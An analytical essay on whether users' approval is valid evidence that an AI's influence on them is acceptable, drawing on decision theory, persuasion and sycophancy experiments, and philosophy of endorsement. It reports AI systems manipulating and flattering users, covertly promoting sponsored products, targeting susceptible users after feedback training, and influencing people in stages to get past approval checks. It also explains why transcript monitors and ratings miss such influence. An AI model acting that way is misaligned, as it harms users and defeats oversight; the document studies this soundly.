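The ban prevents the system from giving stuck Taylor the encouragement that would turn Taylor into a cook or a teacher, even though every version of Taylor wants it. However, the ban would let an assistant order Bob's groceries, provided that the groceries didn't change him. Unambiguous desirability might not allow this, because a version of Bob who had come to believe that supermarkets poison their food would object. Neither rule is therefore simply a more cautious version of the other. Both also compare the system's effects with what would have happened without it, so both depend on a definition of doing nothing, which is difficult to give.

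### When everyone approves of a worse life

Requiring unanimity can also permit an influence that should worry us. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original values. Once anxious, he scores his new situation at −5, but he would consider drinking only one unit even worse. Every version of him prefers the system's policy to inaction, so ParetoUD permits it. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

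The man was at −1 by his earlier values and is at −5 by his current ones. The rule can't account for this drop because it never compares one self's scores with another's. His anxiety lowers his opinion of both options, but each version of him is asked only which option is better.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, uses a similar case to argue against the simplest repair to Thaler and Sunstein's test, which is to ask people both before and after a nudge. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He values life as a parent and life without children highly, and slightly prefers parenthood. If he adopts, he will value both lives very little but still prefer parenthood. A government that nudged him to adopt would have his approval both times. Pettigrew thinks it would be better for him to stay child-free and live with a slight regret than to have a life he hardly values.

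### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's solution is to compare the selves directly. He calls the value that a person places on a life at one time a *local utility*. He argues that to choose well, the person should act on behalf of all their selves, much as a state acts on behalf of citizens who disagree. They should give each self a weight and take the weighted sum of the local utilities, which is their *global utility*. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew requires both because the person may weight their selves differently at the two times.

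He applies this to the unhappy parent and to a happy one, who prefers to be child-free now but would love being a parent. The present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter. If the person stays child-free, their values don't change, so the weights make no difference to that option.

| | Happy parent | Unhappy parent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being child-free, before | 12 | 120 |
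| Value of parenthood, before | 8 | 128 |
| Value of being child-free, after adopting | 4 | 8 |
| Value of parenthood, after adopting | 128 | 12 |
| Global utility of staying child-free | 12 | 120 |
| Global utility of parenthood | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 |

The test now rejects the nudge for the unhappy parent, as Pettigrew wanted. It permits the nudge for the happy parent, as long as he also gives more weight to his present self when asked again after adopting. Pettigrew had introduced this second case as one where the nudge seems wrong, because the government would be changing a citizen's goals. He later says he misapplied the before-and-after test by looking only at the person's values at the time of asking. Readers who still think the government should leave the happy parent alone will count this result against the theory.

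In Bob's case, where the two selves score his conversion at −100 and 100, the weights decide everything.

| Weight on original Bob | Weight on converted Bob | Global utility of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ | ¼ | −50 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 |
| ¼ | ¾ | 50 |

If Bob favours his present self, he rejects the conversion. But Pettigrew also allows people to divide the weight as equally as possible among all their selves. Suppose Bob is 30, expects to live to 80, and gives every year of his life the same weight. Conversion would mean 30 years as original Bob and 50 as a convert, for a global utility of 25. He would approve beforehand and, if he kept the same weights, afterwards too. If he were 50, he would have 30 years left and the global utility would be −25, so the same test would rule out converting him. It seems odd that a system could legitimately convert the younger man just because he would be a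 convert for longer.

### Who sets the weights, and on what scale

Pettigrew lets the person making the choice set the weights, within limits. People normally owe some weight to each of their selves, but they need not give any to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. They might owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. Beyond this, they can favour the selves they recognize themselves in. Bob could therefore give the convert a small weight, or none if he thinks conspiracy theorists are wicked as well as mistaken.

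A nudger has to find out what weights the person uses. Pettigrew suggests looking at what the person says and has chosen, and at what others say and choose. If someone says she can't recognize herself in the parent she would become, she probably gives that parent little weight. Many people have never set any weights. He thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would have set weights that favoured the nudge at both times.

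Many liberals hold that a person's goals are autonomous if she endorses them after reflecting on how she came to have them. Pettigrew points out that this test would not rule out the nudge, because the new parent endorses his new goals. His reason for the limit is instead that a powerful actor should not shape people's goals in this way, which he compares to a government putting party propaganda in schools. So when nobody has set the weights in advance, he relies partly on a limit to the influencer's power that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

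The scale of each self's scores matters as much as the weights. The happy parent's score of 128 is so high that parenthood wins beforehand if the future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. If we divided all of the future self's scores by ten, he would still prefer parenthood to being child-free by the same ratio, but the global utility of parenthood would fall to ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12.8 = 9.2, below the 12 for staying child-free. The result depends on how we convert one self's scores into the other's units, and neither self can settle this by reporting which life it prefers.

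An influencer could exploit this weighting by producing stronger feelings. If conversion made Bob so fanatical that he scored it at 1,000, it would pass the test beforehand even if the convert's score got only a quarter of the weight, since ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 1,000 = 175. Under unambiguous desirability, the convert's fanaticism would make no difference, because original Bob could still reject the conversion.

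Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward, but raise two doubts about the weights. If someone sets new weights at each decision, she may start a plan and then abandon it. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the scores. When original Bob gives his conversion −100, he may already have taken into account his happiness as a convert, so adding the convert's score would count it twice.

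### Choosing how many judges to include

An evaluator could require approval from only two judges, the person before the influence and the person it would actually produce. This is a middle option between giving every possible self a veto and using a weighted sum. Bob's lesson in checking sources would then pass if he still approved of it afterwards, because the possible Bob who had been converted and objected to the lesson would no longer have a vote. His conversion would still fail because the original Bob would reject it.

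However, a system could get round this rule by working in stages, like the recommender that prepared Bob for its request for consent. Original Bob likes the first videos, which praise people who question official accounts, and so does the more suspicious Bob they produce. Suspicious Bob then approves of the conspiracy theories, and so does the converted Bob they produce. Both judges approve at each stage, but nobody has asked original Bob about the conspiracy theories.

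Keeping original Bob as a judge throughout would stop the conversion, but it would bring back lock-in, because he could also veto changes that Bob would later want for good reasons. Giving every reachable self a veto would stop the conversion too, but it would also block the lesson. The evaluator could instead exclude only the selves that manipulation produced, but would first need a way to recognize manipulation without relying on those selves' approval. Carroll and colleagues describe a choice between acting only where the benefit is unambiguous, which favours inaction, and making difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable, which risks allowing harmful influence.

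The number of vetoes to allow should depend partly on how much harm inaction would do. Bob loses little if a video site leaves him alone, so it seems reasonable to give a veto even to a version of himself he is unlikely to become. A therapy chatbot that does nothing may leave a patient in despair, and it would be hard to justify withholding help because of an objection from someone the patient will probably never become. But a patient in despair may also be easy to influence, so removing that veto would make it more important for someone else to check what the chatbot is doing.

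## Whether AI influence raises people's approval of it

Choosing the right judge matters most if AI influence often makes people approve of it. If AI systems change what people buy or believe but seldom change what they think of being influenced, Alice is an unusual case, and an evaluator could usually find out whether an influence was acceptable by asking the person afterwards. But if influence regularly raises people's approval of it, their answers are least reliable for the most persuasive systems.

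Three findings about AI influence are easy to confuse. Suppose a shop's AI assistant steers a customer towards an expensive kettle. If she buys it because of what the assistant told her, the assistant has influenced her. If she doesn't realize that the assistant favoured that kettle, the influence was hidden. If the steering itself makes her think well of being steered, the influence has raised her approval of it. Only raised approval makes an endorsement test circular, and it doesn't follow from the other two findings. A customer can miss the steering and still dislike the kettle once she gets it home, or she can notice all of the steering and be delighted with the kettle.

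A person steered toward a kettle by an AI assistant might approve of the kettle, the assistant, or the steering itself. An endorsement test is about approval of the steering, but the experiments so far mostly measure what people think of the product or the assistant.

### Steering readers towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured influence, detection and later approval in one shopping task. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States, and each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books that came up, marked them as sponsored, and promoted them in different ways. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models, including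 GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In one chat group, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to take a sponsored book. One of these three groups also got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Finally, the researchers explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again.

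| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
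| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Persuasion raised how often people chose a sponsored book to 61.2 percent, from the 20 percent expected by chance. Only 22.3 percent of the main persuasion group noticed any bias. The warning and labels improved detection accuracy, which is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. They did not significantly reduce how often people chose a sponsored book.

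It is less clear whether persuasion raised anyone's approval. Before the debriefing, between 30.3 and 38.7 percent of each group kept their book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant produced genuine conviction, since people it had merely pressured would have taken the dollar instead. That is possible, because a reader choosing freely should find a better match than a randomly marked book, and persuasion may have made up for the worse match by making people value their book more. But people may also be little better than chance at picking a novel from a short description, in which case persuasion changed which book they chose but had little effect on how much they valued it.

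Chat users did report a more satisfying experience than search users. This was true even when the assistant described every book neutrally, so persuasion can't be the whole explanation. Chat users were no more confident that their book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it.

After the debriefing, most people who had kept their book still kept it. The share keeping their book fell by 5 points from about a third of participants, so about one in seven keepers gave it up. Many of the keepers had never chosen a sponsored book. If keepers in the main persuasion group had chosen sponsored books as often as everyone else, and only those who had chosen one changed their minds, then roughly a quarter of those with sponsored books did so.

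The debriefing also left some of the assistant's influence in place. The tactics most closely associated with success made the other books look worse, by adding caveats or by describing them briefly and flatly. A reader who was told which books were sponsored would learn that the assistant had a motive to steer her, but she still wouldn't know whether she would have loved a book it had undersold.

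### More influence without better ratings

People can also recognize that a system has influenced them without thinking any better of it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned before the conversation, regardless of what the participant thought.

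For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, income and household. It also matched its style to the personality of half the participants, chosen independently of the first half. Everyone received the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments.

When the arguments were personal, 59.2 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent when they weren't. Participants noticed something, too. They rated the AI's influence on their decision at 5.20 out of 7 on average, against 4.46 without the personal arguments. But Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in any of seven other ratings, which included the quality and correctness of the advice, trust in the system, and willingness to use it again. The average rating for quality was 5.92 without personal arguments and 5.86 with them. Given how much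 individual ratings varied, the personal arguments probably raised the average by no more than about 0.3 points, if they raised it at all. (Matching people's style had no reliable effect on their decisions or their ratings.)

People who had disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had the most room to move. They also rated its advice as less correct than other participants did. An evaluator who used these ratings to estimate how much the advice had influenced each group would have concluded that the most influenced group was the least influenced.

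This is good evidence that influence can grow without approval growing too. It applies only to the extra influence from personalization, because every participant talked to a system that was trying to persuade them. A comparison group with a neutral adviser would show whether persuasion itself had affected the ratings. The participants were also discussing companies they couldn't identify, and had little reason to be grateful for the result.

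People may even attribute the AI's influence to something else. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with a description, an AI summary of customer reviews, and four actual reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries to make a favourable and an unfavourable version for each product. Participants rated each product after reading the description, and again after each of the other two sources.

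A summary moved participants' opinion of a product toward its own assessment by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The effect was larger when they saw the summary before the reviews. Yet they consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5 percent.

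Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much summaries influence them, but they did not plan this analysis in advance, and the conclusion depends on treating helpfulness and influence as the same thing. A shopper could form an opinion from the summary, read reviews that confirm it, and reasonably say that the reviews helped more because they made her sure. Still, if people give a source little credit, its influence probably doesn't raise their approval of it much. The danger is that they approve of the purchase without considering how the summary contributed to it, so asking whether they are happy with their choice never leads them to examine the summary.

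### When an AI system agrees with people

Influence and approval rise together when a system tells people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it was by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

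The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read an AI response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to support the user's actions or not to.

In the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or put things right. They also rated its responses 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to return to it. The three differences given in points were all larger in the imagined disputes. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2026.

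There are two possible explanations for the higher ratings. Perhaps the chatbot convinces a man that he was right to leave his brother off the guest list, and he then rates its advice highly because he thinks it was correct. This would be self-validating influence of the kind that affected Bob, since the man would be judging the chatbot by an opinion it gave him. Or perhaps people simply enjoy agreement, in which case a man who was already certain he was right would also rate the chatbot highly, though it hadn't changed his mind.

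Cheng and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations by comparing the two groups, because they randomly assigned the chatbot but not whether people changed their minds. Either way, the ratings are a poor test of the advice, since people gave higher ratings to responses that made them less willing to repair a relationship. If the man merely enjoyed the agreement, an evaluator could ask him again in a month, when the pleasure has worn off, but waiting may not help if he has come to believe he was right.

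The gap between the groups may also come partly from the critical chatbot, which could have persuaded some people that they had behaved badly. If so, it influenced people too, but they rated it lower. A system can therefore lose approval by influencing people, especially when it tells them something unwelcome. Accepting whatever influence people rate highly would favour the flattering chatbot even if the critical one had helped them more.

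Warning people about sycophancy may change their opinion of a chatbot more easily than it changes the chatbot's effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people used a version of GPT-4o to discuss a real conflict. The researchers had instructed the model to take the user's side. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to their relationships.

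The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The other two labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to return to it, and made it seem less objective, but neither reliably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The title claims slightly more than the figures support. The strongest label reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and people's sense of being right by 0.09. Only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the data for that label are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 in how right people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore show that the labels did not have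 a large effect, but they may have had a small one. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the chatbot's influence remained.

With such a label in place, a company that looked only at user ratings would see trust fall to a more reasonable level and might wrongly assume that users were now discounting the flattery.

An evaluator could try to bypass ratings by looking for manipulation in the conversations. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about topics such as investing or loneliness. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as encouraging unnecessary spending) or benign (such as pointing out cheaper options). Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after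 the conversation. The researchers report that existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics did little to identify the people whose beliefs had moved most. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but they consistently underestimated its size. So a reviewer who finds nothing manipulative in a transcript can't infer that the conversation had little effect.

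### What happens in ordinary use

Outside experiments, people choose their own topics and may talk to an assistant for months. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgments that don't reflect their own values, or take actions they would not otherwise have chosen.

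An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each of three problems.

| Potential problem | What would count as severe |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant |
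| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the assistant |

More than 95 percent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating. The scale has only four levels, so Opus 4.5 and the human raters could still disagree about which cases are moderate and which are severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of the severe cases, the assistant emphatically agreed with users that they were being followed or had a divine mission, and when they returned with larger claims, it confirmed those too.

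To find out how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set in which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This result from real use is what one would expect if influence raises approval of itself.

However, the association between influence and approval has other explanations. Someone who wants reassurance may steer a conversation towards it and then rate the assistant highly for providing it, without changing his mind. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give feedback. The classification itself partly depends on how the user behaves. A user who tells the assistant "I only trust your ethical guidance" meets the description of a severe case, and will probably also click the thumbs-up. Some of the association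 may therefore arise because the same enthusiasm affects both the classification and the rating.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, someone had adopted a distorted belief and apparently acted on it, and most of these people still held the belief. In another 0.018 percent, someone had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant wrote and then regretted it, with some saying "It wasn't me."

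The researchers looked mainly for regret when identifying distorted actions, and for actions based on false beliefs when identifying distorted beliefs. This would have produced part of the contrast between the two even if people regretted both equally often. The figures also leave out users who regretted a message but never told Claude, and users who realized a year later that there had been no conspiracy. So the contrast doesn't establish that people can disown words that someone else wrote for them but not beliefs that they have come to share, although that would fit the difference between Bob, whose standards changed, and someone who acts against standards she still has.

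A transcript also shows only the conversation that took place. If a user was grateful after the assistant took her side, the transcript doesn't show what she would have thought if it had disagreed. To make that comparison, a researcher would have to randomly assign users to an assistant that takes their side or one that disagrees.

### Whether training exploits the loop

If people approve of influence, training an AI system to win approval could teach it to influence them. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, this becomes more likely as the system optimizes over a longer period. If changing a person would raise the system's long-run average score, then over a long enough period its best policy is to change them, even if that lowers the score at first.

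A simple case shows why. Suppose that changing someone costs the system $c$ points once, compared with leaving her alone, and that her changed self then gives it $g$ more points at every later step. Over $H$ steps, the system's net gain is

$$g(H-1) - c,$$

which is positive when $H > 1 + c/g$. For Bob, scored by his approval at each moment, $c$ and $g$ are both 100, which gives the same three-step threshold as before. Someone harder to convert might cost 1,000 points and then yield only 5 extra points a day. A system trained to get a good score over a month would leave her alone, but one trained over a year would start working on her at once.

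A short horizon is not always safe, since a single step was enough in Bob's case when the values he ended up with were used to score everything. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may never find, and it applies only if the higher score lasts. If a person returns to her old values as soon as the system stops influencing her, the system has to keep working to change her. Even so, the result gives developers a reason to be careful about rewarding a system for how satisfied people are after many months of use.

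In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether training would produce such policies in practice. They trained language models on positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. The models learned to manipulate and deceive these users. When only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else well. Adding safety training or having another model filter the outputs helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

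These were small experiments with models that are now old, and the researchers decided how susceptible the simulated users would be. The experiments show that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit a susceptible group if there is one. Exploitation of the 2 percent would be especially hard to detect from the model's average rating or a random sample of conversations, because both would come almost entirely from people it treated well.

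In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. The company explained that May that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the usual evaluations had looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

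In that case, the users' approval was a worse guide than the unease of a few testers. The episode shows that training on approval can produce flattery, which is enough to make approval a bad training signal. But nobody established that the update had changed users' values or beliefs in a way that made them judge it more favourably.

Developers now supplement human ratings with other signals, including examples generated from written principles, but this may not remove the problem. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. Conversations with this potential also became more common in the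 feedback data during 2025, particularly after May. The researchers don't know why, though a change in who gave feedback could explain it.

The experiments with newer models show what those models can do when someone tells them to persuade. GPT-5.4, the most recent model in any of the experiments above, had instructions to argue for a ranking in the investment study, and the shopping assistants had instructions to sell sponsored books. To find out what training on approval has taught a current model, researchers would have to compare versions with and without that training, and let both talk to people without any instruction to persuade.

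### An experiment that would isolate self-validation

The missing comparison is between people who have been exposed to an influence and people who have not, with both groups judging that influence. Researchers could repeat the bookshop experiment with two randomly assigned groups, one talking to the assistant that promotes sponsored books and the other to a neutral assistant. Everyone would then read the same full account of what the persuasive assistant does, including how it plays down other books, and answer the question "Would it be acceptable for an assistant to do this to you?"

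If the persuaded group says yes more often, the influence has raised approval of itself. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had more people who don't mind sales talk. Both groups get the same account because otherwise the persuaded group might approve only because they hadn't noticed anything. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people in each group to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, and about as many would be enough here.

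None of the studies above made this comparison. The book experiment came closest, since it had random assignment, a debriefing, and a second choice afterwards, but that choice was between a book and a dollar. *DeliberationBench* also had a control group, but it compared how far people's opinions moved. The psychiatric follow-ups had no group of patients randomly assigned to go untreated.

Even a clear result from the bookshop would not settle Alice's case. A conversation of a few minutes can change which novel someone wants, but it is unlikely to change what she thinks an assistant should be allowed to do to her. If the two groups gave the same answers, the influence might just have been too brief. The experiment would need to last months and involve something people care about, such as their health or relationships.

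That raises an ethical problem, because researchers would have to expose people to an influence that might worsen their values. They could reduce the risk by comparing two versions of an assistant that a company already considers fit for release, the second of which agrees with users slightly more often. After six months, both groups of users would read the same pairs of unlabelled conversations, one from each version, and say which assistant they would want for themselves. If each group preferred the version it had been using, familiarity could be the reason. The researchers could test this by adding a third version that was just as unfamiliar to the other users but no more agreeable than the first. If its users preferred their own version less strongly than users of the agreeable version preferred theirs, the agreement itself had probably made users of the agreeable version approve of it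 more.

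## Whether a judgment must be free of influence to count as evidence

Suppose such an experiment showed that using an agreeable assistant for six months makes people approve of agreeable assistants. An evaluator might then ignore what users say about the assistant. But people who never used it were also influenced, perhaps by a newspaper or by a parent who distrusted flattery. If the evaluator rejects every judgment that has been influenced, there is nobody left to ask, but if the evaluator rejects none on that ground, Bob's approval of his own conversion counts as much as anyone's.

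### The regress of higher-order approval

One way out would be to find a kind of approval that needs no further support. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures because they want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. He describes one drug addict who hates his craving and doesn't want it to move him, and another who is delighted with his and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks that by taking sides among their desires, both make the favoured desire more truly their own. He calls someone who doesn't care which desire moves him a "wanton". *Free Will* (Watson, 1982) reprints Frankfurt's essay with Watson's own criticism of it.

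An endorsement test has a similar structure, because it relies on what a person thinks of a change in her desires. It therefore faces the same objection, that a higher-order wish used to validate a desire needs validation too. Watson points out that the wish is just another desire, so bringing it into a conflict only adds a contender. Someone could be a wanton about her higher-order wishes too. Irving Thalberg asked why such a wish should be more truly the person's own than the desire it concerns. Marilyn Friedman's example of the woman who wished she didn't hate washing the dishes raises the same doubt, and appealing to a still higher wish only repeats the question. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the series of higher-order wishes, and said that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from continuing it.

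Frankfurt thought a person could end the regress of higher-order desires without being arbitrary, by committing himself decisively. For example, a man may want, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can answer that the question doesn't arise. Watson replies that this is arbitrary, because refusing to go higher doesn't give any authority to the desire at which he stops. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

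*Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes Frankfurt's later comparison with checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures several times may settle on an answer because she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Frankfurt also came to require wholeheartedness, which Greenspan describes as resolving any conflict among the higher-order desires and as a way of stopping the regress.

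This is a better answer than fatigue, because it is reasonable to be confident after several checks that could each have exposed a mistake. But it doesn't help when someone has engineered the approval. A woman who adds up her bill on a rigged calculator gets the same total every time and becomes just as confident. Converted Bob has no reservations either, because the conversion removed them.

Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, explains that on Frankfurt's view a person's free will depends only on how his mind is structured when he acts. Critics object that a manipulated person could have the right structure. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom another person deliberately got addicted. He thinks both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light.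 Frankfurt may be right about responsibility, but an endorsement test is meant to establish whether the other person treated the addict well. The addict's delight in his craving is poor evidence of that, even if the delight is truly his own.

Watson's account separates valuing something from merely desiring it. A person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. This explains why a kleptomaniac's urge to steal has less authority than his judgment that he shouldn't, but it does not explain where the judgment came from. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people to like their lives. Watson points out in his introduction that these people might well have the higher-order wishes that Frankfurt requires, and he adds in a footnote that the problem also applies to his own essay.

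### Why no judge is free of influence

No one is free of all influence, so the regress cannot end with an uninfluenced judge. Watson argues that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others they keep. For example, a woman brought up to think divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. She can dismiss this aversion because she has other values to judge it by, and she acquired those from somewhere too. If she stood back from all her values at once, she would have nothing to judge with.

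The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that parents should keep a child's important options open until she can choose among them. In a thesis on this argument, Murdoch says that Feinberg defines an open future in terms of the right of self-determination and the good of self-fulfilment. This looks circular, because the parents help to form the self whose choices they are supposed to respect.

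Feinberg replied that the self forms gradually. Even a very young child has a temperament and responds to what her parents do, and her share in shaping herself grows as she gets older. At each stage, the person who chooses is partly the product of other people and partly of an earlier, less developed self. A girl of six may take up the violin because her mother plays it. At sixteen her mother still influences her, but she can decide for herself whether to continue, based on ten years of lessons and concerts.

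On this account, independence is a matter of degree, and influence can increase it as well as reduce it. Feinberg's reply works best when the child can push back and when teachers, friends and books also influence her. It is less reassuring when an influence weakens her ability to push back or cuts her off from those other influences.

Requiring judges to be free of influence would also discredit far too much. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that our values are unjustified because evolution shaped them without tracking moral truth. They start with a smaller case, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

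You could ask a botanist, because the pill affected only one belief. But if an argument discredits all our values, it also discredits any value we might use to correct the others. Even the decision to follow whatever moral theory is true would be open to the same doubt. Dale and Saad say such sweeping arguments are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so much of what we believe.

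Requiring judges to be free of influence has the same defect. It would discredit Alice's contentment with her diet, but also her earlier wish to be healthy, which she may have picked up from a doctor. It would even discredit the evaluator's respect for independent judgment, since someone taught him that too. Doubting a specific influence is more useful, because the rest of the person's judgment can still be used to check it.

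### Using a source of belief to check itself

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, studies a similar problem about knowledge, asking how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. The simplest way is to collect a track record. For example, a man believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and someone else looks and confirms it. If 97 percent of such beliefs turned out to be correct, the senses would seem reliable, but whoever checked the beliefs would have had to use her own senses. A camera wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would still have to look at the photographs.

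Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because anyone who accepts its premises is already trusting the senses in practice, even though the conclusion isn't one of those premises. He still thinks the argument can justify its conclusion. If seeing a goldfinch in normal conditions is enough to justify believing that one is there, the observer doesn't first have to prove that eyesight is reliable. She can gather many such beliefs and then draw a conclusion about eyesight. The argument would not persuade someone who distrusted the senses, since he would reject the observations, but it could reassure someone who relies on her senses and wonders whether she should.

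Alston also argues that nobody can justify a belief, then everything used to justify it, and so on until nothing is left unexamined. He compares this to tying something down with a rope: we can secure any particular belief, but we can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope. Applied to values, this suggests that a person can use some of her values to assess others without first proving that all of them are sound. (The comparison assumes that she can be right or wrong about whether an influence was good.)

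But Alston's tolerance seems to allow too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses a guru whose followers check his reliability by asking him whether his statements are true. It also describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. It is, but her method seems worthless, because a faulty gauge would also have passed every check.

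Circular support also can't dispel a specific doubt. Someone who has reason to think his colour vision is faulty can't settle the matter by looking at more colours, and has to check in some other way.

Alice's approval of her assistant is more like Roxanne's gauge than like the senses. Nobody can study the physical world without using the senses, but Alice can learn about her diet from a blood test, or from the instruction she wrote before the assistant soothed her. She also has a specific reason to doubt her approval, because the developers trained the assistant to satisfy her. Alston's argument gives her good grounds for relying on her values in general, but not on the contentment that the assistant may have produced.

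### When one party arranged all the judgments

People's judgments often support one another. A nurse believes that honesty is important, remembers a patient who was hurt by a lie, and admires a colleague for being blunt. These came from different people and events, which nobody had coordinated. They could easily have conflicted, so their agreement is some evidence in their favor. This is part of what makes reflective equilibrium attractive.

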